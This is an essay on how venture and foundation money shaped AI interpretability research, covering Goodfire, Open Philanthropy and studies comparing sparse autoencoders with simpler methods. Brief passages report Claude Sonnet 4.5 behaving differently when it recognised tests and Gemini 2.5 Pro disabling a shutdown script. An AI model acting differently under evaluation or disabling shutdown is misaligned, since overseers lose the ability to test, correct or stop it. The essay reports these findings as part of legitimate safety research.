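One argument for venture funding is the scale of Goodfire's rounds. The company raised $57 million in its first year or so, more than Open Philanthropy spent on all of AI safety in 2023. Such large sums matter most for expensive work, such as training SAEs on very large models or hiring researchers who could earn several hundred thousand dollars a year at an AI company. In February 2026 Goodfire described collecting activations from a model with a trillion weights, which would be difficult on a university budget.

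However, the money went to one company, while Open Philanthropy spread its $8.1 million over 13 awards. Foundations can also make large grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving granted $160 million, more than Goodfire's Series B, to Resolution, the nonprofit that Timaeus joined. Resolution covers more subjects than interpretability, but the grant shows that a new nonprofit can raise money on a similar scale without selling shares.

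Investors can also increase their support quickly. Goodfire's funding rounds grew from $7 million to $150 million in 18 months, while Open Philanthropy took roughly two years to double its support for David Bau's lab. But the dates of Goodfire's rounds don't show how long each took to arrange, so they are better evidence of rapid growth than of fast decisions. Foundations can also decide quickly, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution. A startup can also change direction without asking permission.

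The remaining argument is that paying users reveal whether a method works. An early supporter of Leap Labs argued that if interpretability is going to help with very powerful AI, people need to be using it in ordinary products long before such AI exists. Researchers can easily convince themselves that a feature is meaningful, but Rakuten will notice if a detector misses a customer's address. Customers also enforce the comparison with simpler methods that Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences demanded in their calls for proposals.

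A customer's problem may have little to do with safety, though. A detector of personal data, for example, doesn't have to work on a deceptive model. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more relevant because Goodfire can study advanced models during training, which outsiders can almost never do. But Apollo gets access to unreleased models and training data under the same program, so a nonprofit can also obtain this kind of contact with users, at least when an AI company is under public pressure to allow it.

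### Closed results

A company may keep its best findings secret because competitors could use them. Leap Labs considered keeping its engine proprietary, and Goodfire's platform is a commercial product. If secrecy became normal, investors could fund much progress that other researchers never see.

Goodfire has published more than this worry implies. It has released free SAEs and work on parameter decomposition, and in October 2026 it published a long essay by Nick Cammarata, one of its researchers. Cammarata disputed the superposition hypothesis, arguing that better tools usually reveal one main meaning in a neuron that seems to have several. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one neuron that responds to foxes' faces, cats' faces, the fronts of cars and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. Cammarata concluded that it detects pointed objects.

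In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in an early language model, GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid but in some ways overstated, and warns that the old and new percentages don't measure the same thing. Neel Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of a neuron. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might also do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

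Outsiders could make these objections within days because the essay was public. The essay also cast doubt on the main reason for using SAEs, the method behind Goodfire's early releases, so the company was willing to publish a result that could make some of its own work look less useful.

Goodfire's OpenAI work will be harder to judge because its main readers are inside OpenAI. Apollo, by contrast, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes Goodfire's terms as the vaguest of the four, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

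Nonprofit status doesn't guarantee open results either. Transluce cannot publish its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that all four organizations have narrow access and none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen. The access agreement seems to limit publication more than the assessor's legal form does.

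### Pressure to sell products

A Series B investor who wants a tenfold return needs Goodfire to become worth $12.5 billion, or more if it issues new shares. If buyers then valued the company at ten times its annual revenue, it would need revenue of $1.25 billion a year. Goodfire would find it hard to earn that from a few close partnerships, so managers might move their best researchers from slow research on how networks work to features that customers will pay for.

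Goodfire says it will keep investing in basic research, and its publications so far support this. In June 2026 it released a study of why larger models learn more, with no obvious commercial use. Basic research may also have raised the company's value. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire. But the company had raised $150 million only months earlier, and commercial pressure usually grows when money is running out.

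Leap Labs may be the better warning that a company's research agenda can change, though it has raised comparatively little from investors. It moved from explaining AI models to analyzing scientific data while it was still very small. An organization that depends on sales may change its agenda sooner than one with patient investors and enough money for several years.

### Ownership by an AI developer

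Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, which might one day inspect Anthropic's model Claude. If Goodfire found a serious flaw in Claude, it would have to decide whether to embarrass one of its shareholders. Financial auditors normally avoid such ties with their clients for this reason.

Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is so small that direct influence is unlikely. If the Series A investors bought 20 percent of the company, which is common for such a round, Anthropic's $1 million bought 0.4 percent. Menlo is a more important connection, because it runs a fund with Anthropic and has a seat on Goodfire's board. OpenAI gave Goodfire access to its internal models despite a competitor's investment, so it evidently considered the risk manageable.

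A sale would be a much bigger problem than a small stake. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, other developers would have had good reason to keep Goodfire away from their models, and its researchers would have had to report OpenAI's failures to their own employer. Goodfire turned OpenAI down partly because it hoped to sell to several developers, so for now its commercial interest favors independence, though a high enough offer could change that. Nobody can buy shares in a nonprofit such as Transluce, but an AI company could still hire away its staff.

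## Whether money or research results changed the agendas

In 2024 many interpretability researchers were training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and cataloguing the features they found. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on them. By December 2025 the same team was advising researchers to start from a practical problem and try simple methods first, including steering, probes and prompting.

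The rest of the field changed its agenda less than that suggests. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this pragmatic style, out of a field of hundreds. The estimate is loose, because its list of names includes Lee Sharkey, whose work on parameter decomposition is a fairly ambitious attempt at reverse-engineering.

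Funders may have changed the agendas by paying for different research, or they may have followed results that would have changed people's minds anyway. Funders, advisers and researchers may instead have changed their views together because they all talk to one another. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what the researchers found and when.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of steering a model toward a concept and of detecting the concept in text. The team, mostly at Stanford, included Christopher Potts and Atticus Geiger, whose groups are both Open Philanthropy grantees.

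The team took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, DeepMind's set of SAEs. For each concept, they collected 72 responses that included it and 72 that did not. They then had a Gemma model answer ten everyday instructions per concept while each method tried to work the concept into the answers. Another language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($r$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score was

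$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

or zero if any of the three was zero. A fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, although the ordinary average of its marks would be 1.33.

One of the simplest methods they tested is called difference in means. Researchers average the model's activations over responses with the concept, subtract the average over responses without it, and add a multiple of the result to the activations $h$ as the model runs:

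$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}})$$

The table gives averages over two model sizes and two layers in each. Detection scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training a small add-on to the weights) | 0.615 | — |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
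| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, with labeled examples used to pick the feature | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | — | 0.914 |

The SAE averaged 0.165 on steering, equivalent to about one answer in six scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0. On detection, it did worse than a classifier that only counts words. Labeled examples fixed most of the detection problem but did not improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detecting concepts but worse than the SAE at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer well.

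The methods that beat SAEs were also cheap, while an SAE requires a large training run before anyone can use it. Wu and colleagues estimate that each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, or less than $5 for all 72,000.

The comparison relied on Neuronpedia's labels, a weakness that became important later. A language model had written the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label was wrong, the SAE lost points for failing to produce a concept that its feature never represented. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that this explained at least part of the SAE's poor result.

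### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probes. They found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to help with some uses, such as spotting poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simpler tools. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say this happened repeatedly and admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

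Two of the co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on DeepMind's own test, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in March 2025. The team wanted a task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and chose detecting harmful user requests.

The team expected SAEs to have an advantage here because an ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features is less able to do this and should work better on unfamiliar requests. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking for synonyms of the key words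 in a dangerous prompt.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. It also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. That probe did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE was evidently losing information that mattered for the task.

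SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as brackets at the end of a prompt. The team removed these before running the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probe because it could otherwise have learned those differences.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They said their own experiment would not have justified this on its own. They also cited negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Wu and colleagues on steering, and another group on removing knowledge from models.

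Sam Marks of Anthropic disputed what the test had shown, arguing in an exchange with Nanda that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalize better, so the result was evidence about interpretability in general more than about SAEs. He thought that using an ordinary probe only as a classifier doesn't involve understanding anything, and that if it solves a problem, the problem didn't need interpretability. Nanda replied that SAEs ought to be useful for tasks people care about, and that he could have accepted SAEs losing narrowly, but not by so much.

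Marks had a stake in this because he had developed methods based on SAEs. But his objection shows that two well-informed researchers could accept the same data and still disagree about what to work on next.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extends the argument from SAEs to the whole field. Nanda's team recommends that researchers choose a "proxy task", a problem on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress toward safer future models. The team also recommends trying the easiest methods first and inventing new ones only when those fail.

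The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior. The rate unexpectedly fell to 0 percent, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, after which misaligned behavior appeared about 8 percent of the time. The best version of this direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

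In another case, DeepMind explained a model's behavior without needing to examine its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The team says it changed direction mainly because AI models now do more interesting things and because ambitious reverse-engineering has made disappointing progress. It says it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations instead of whether they helped with a task. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

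These statements come from an interested party, since the team was explaining its own decision and inviting others to join it. Nanda makes the same case to other safety researchers in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the written summary of a talk published by FAR AI. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

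*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability projects by how they compare with black-box methods. Studying a model's internals takes extra work that black-box methods avoid, and projects survive by doing well in the comparison, whether or not they produce any understanding. The same objection applies to funders who ask for such comparisons, though Open Philanthropy was willing to fund research into why interpretability methods fail.

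### Results from 2026

Later research has both strengthened and weakened the case against SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9 percent of those features. Real models may differ from artificial data, but a test like this is hard to replace because nobody knows the true features of a real model.

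Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reversed the AxBench result. They suspected that the feature labels were at fault, so they labeled features using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, instead of having a language model describe each feature. They ran the posts through the model, and a feature that fired on most posts tagged "baseball" and few others got the label "baseball". They tested only the 50 best matches.

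Steering with these features came close to LoRA, though prompting still did better. On the same model in AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 and SAEs between 0.14 and 0.19. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with Neuronpedia's labels and got weak results similar to AxBench's original SAE results. So the AxBench scores were right, but they measured the labels as well as the SAEs.

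The two studies address slightly different questions. Someone who needs to steer a model toward a given concept depends on the SAE having a good feature for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen picked the features that best matched their labels. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and recommend SAEs more for research than for products. This is close to DeepMind's position, so the 2026 results aren't evidence that its decision was a mistake.

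### The order of events

| Date | Research | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Independent researchers and Anthropic publish early SAE results | Open Philanthropy funds Apollo's launch and EleutherAI's team |
| May 2024 | Anthropic trains SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet | Open Philanthropy gives Apollo $2.2 million in general support |
| August–September 2024 | DeepMind releases Gemma Scope | Goodfire raises $7 million; Open Philanthropy funds Geiger's group |
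| October 2024 | Anthropic finds SAE steering no better than prompting at reducing bias | An outside count finds that evaluations dominate Open Philanthropy's technical grants |
| January 2025 | Apollo publishes parameter decomposition and a review of open problems; Wu and colleagues publish AxBench | — |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues report on SAE probes | Open Philanthropy opens its $40 million call |
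| March 2025 | DeepMind gives SAE research a lower priority | — |
| April 2025 | Goodfire releases SAEs for DeepSeek's R1 | Open Philanthropy's call closes; Goodfire raises $50 million |
| June 2025 | Sharkey's team, now at Goodfire, improves parameter decomposition | — |
| December 2025 | DeepMind argues for pragmatic interpretability | — |
| February 2026 | Korznikov and colleagues test SAEs on artificial data | Goodfire raises $150 million |
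| May 2026 | Jørgensen and Hansen partly reverse AxBench | Applications close for Schmidt Sciences' pilot |

Most of the turn against SAEs happened between January and March 2025. Experiments like these take months, so the researchers must have started most of them in 2024, before they could have read each other's papers or Open Philanthropy's call.

### Whether funders led

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call came too late to explain the negative results. It opened in February, after AxBench came out, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is dated February 23. Open Philanthropy aimed to make decisions within two months, so it is very unlikely to have paid anyone through the call before April.

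Older grants are a more likely influence. Wu and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy with some of their funding, and Geiger's group had received its grant four months before the study came out. But the grant's public description did not require a test of SAEs, and Open Philanthropy apparently did not ask for the study.

The call could still have affected what happened next. It required comparisons with black-box methods, and Schmidt Sciences asked for them too a year later. Both pass the terms test for the researchers who accepted the money. A group already losing interest in SAEs now had a financial reason to drop them, and one that still liked them had a reason to add a practical test.

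The case that money changed the agendas is stronger for the move toward evaluations than for the move away from SAEs. Open Philanthropy's technical grants shifted toward evaluations during 2024, before most of the negative SAE results and before Apollo's interpretability researchers left. This shift could have influenced Apollo, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

Investors seem even less likely to have changed the agendas. Goodfire raised $50 million within weeks of DeepMind's announcement and released new SAEs the same month. The investors had probably agreed to the deal before they could read DeepMind's report. Still, if money alone had set the direction, a round that size should have drawn researchers toward SAEs, but many were losing interest in them at the time.

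### Whether funders followed

In the guide to its call, which Coefficient Giving now hosts, Open Philanthropy based its doubts about SAEs largely on published research. Anthropic produced the study on reducing bias and OpenAI some of the work on reconstruction errors. AI companies paid the researchers who did these studies, so a foundation's preferences can't easily explain the findings.

Comparing DeepMind's interpretability team with grant-funded researchers also suggests that research results, rather than foundation money, changed the agendas. DeepMind's team doesn't depend on grants and could afford to keep training SAEs, but it stopped prioritizing them in the same few months that grant-funded researchers were having doubts.

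However, the teams inside companies are not a clean comparison group. DeepMind relied partly on AxBench, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. Several projects that DeepMind uses to illustrate the pragmatic approach came from trainees in MATS, a program that Open Philanthropy also supports. Employers can also influence what their researchers study. Google has a use for monitors that need little compute on its products, and DeepMind's researchers pointed out that linear probes could provide them. Nobody outside Google knows whether managers encouraged the change.

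Anthropic saw the same evidence and continued this line of research. In the same week as DeepMind's report, it published work on tracing a model's reasoning with transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. Its researchers also used simple steering when that worked better, as with Sonnet 4.5. Researchers could evidently draw different conclusions from the negative results. Those who had hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts had more reason to be disappointed than those who, like Marks, had always treated SAEs as a rough tool.

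### Whether a shared circle moved together

The same people appear throughout this history. Nanda co-wrote two of the negative studies and advised Wu and colleagues on choosing SAE features for a third. Wu and colleagues also thank Jake Mendel for discussing their work's direction and framing, but don't say whether he was still at Apollo or already at Open Philanthropy.

Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review of open problems for Schmidt Sciences, and DeepMind later cited it for its list of flaws in SAEs. At least 14 of the review's authors came from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, and five more were at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One of the 14, Bilal Chughtai of Apollo, had co-written DeepMind's pragmatic manifesto by the end of the year.

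Open Philanthropy says it consulted technical advisers on its list of topics. It doesn't name them in the call, but there were few experts to choose from, and many of them had received its grants. If it asked its grantees which topics were promising and then announced those topics as priorities, it was both following researchers' agendas and influencing them.

The four negative studies are only partly independent evidence. Two shared authors, and one of those authors, Nanda, advised a third. If he had a mistaken idea of how to choose a fair baseline, it could have affected all three. Wu and colleagues also tested SAEs that DeepMind had trained, using labels from Neuronpedia. A flaw in either the SAEs or the labels could affect the results of anyone who relied on them, and the labels did turn out to have such a flaw.

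Jørgensen and Hansen, who found this, work at the Technical University of Denmark with money from the Novo Nordisk Foundation and a Danish research center. They had no obvious reason to care what Open Philanthropy wanted, and they were still working on SAEs more than a year after DeepMind had moved on. Their work is some evidence that researchers in other places were asking different questions, though one team can't show what the field would have done with different funders.

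People in the same circle don't necessarily copy one another. Marks and Nanda disagreed in public, and Anthropic and DeepMind chose different methods. The simplest explanation is that a few experiments changed people's minds and personal connections spread the news quickly. Open Philanthropy's call then made the new view more profitable to hold. On this account, research results started the change and funding helped spread it.

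### What funders, founders and critics have said

Few of the people involved have said directly that money changed an agenda. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as "partly an experiment" to learn how much demand there was for safety funding, and it admitted a bias toward familiar subjects. Both statements are fairly candid for a funder, which has an interest in appearing useful and neutral.

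Among founders, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus has come closest to saying that money changed a research agenda. He attributed a change of plan partly to a shortage of funds. Founders have reason to play down the influence of money, because their peers may take a group less seriously if it seems to choose its research to suit funders. They may also exaggerate that influence while raising funds.

DeepMind's complaint that the field over-invested in SAEs is mainly about researchers' time. DeepMind doesn't blame foundations, and it says its own researchers, whom the company paid, made the same mistake. If that is right, researchers' enthusiasm was enough to cause the over-investment, and funders only had to follow it.

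### Companies, universities and nonprofits

If money determined where each agenda ended up, expensive methods should have survived in companies and cheap ones in universities and nonprofits. Some of the evidence fits. Anthropic continued with transcoders, Goodfire hired the parameter-decomposition team, and the Stanford group found that directions that took little computing to find could beat SAEs. DeepMind also says that simple techniques need less computing and so suit researchers outside the AI companies.

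DeepMind turned away from SAEs, the expensive method, even though it is the wealthiest employer in the comparison. Universities could keep studying SAEs because DeepMind had already paid to train them and released them for free. Jørgensen and Hansen ran their experiments for most forums within a day on one machine with high-end AI chips, and for some forums on a gaming graphics card. Wu and colleagues chose their models partly because trained SAEs were available. They had to do full fine-tuning themselves, and tested it on only 20 of the 500 concepts.

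Access to models explains some cases better than money or computing does. Anthropic could steer Sonnet 4.5 during an audit because it had the weights and was testing the model before release. A university with a $10 million grant could not have done the same without Anthropic's permission. DeepMind credits part of Anthropic's success to early access to new models and their training data. As more researchers take up practical problems in the newest models, more of the work will probably happen inside AI companies or under agreements like the one OpenAI made with Goodfire, Apollo and Transluce.

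Hiring explains other agenda changes. Parameter decomposition, for example, moved from Apollo to Goodfire with its researchers. Goodfire's $50 million funding round surely made it easier to hire them, so the effects of hiring and money are hard to separate, but the researchers had published the method three months before Goodfire announced the round.
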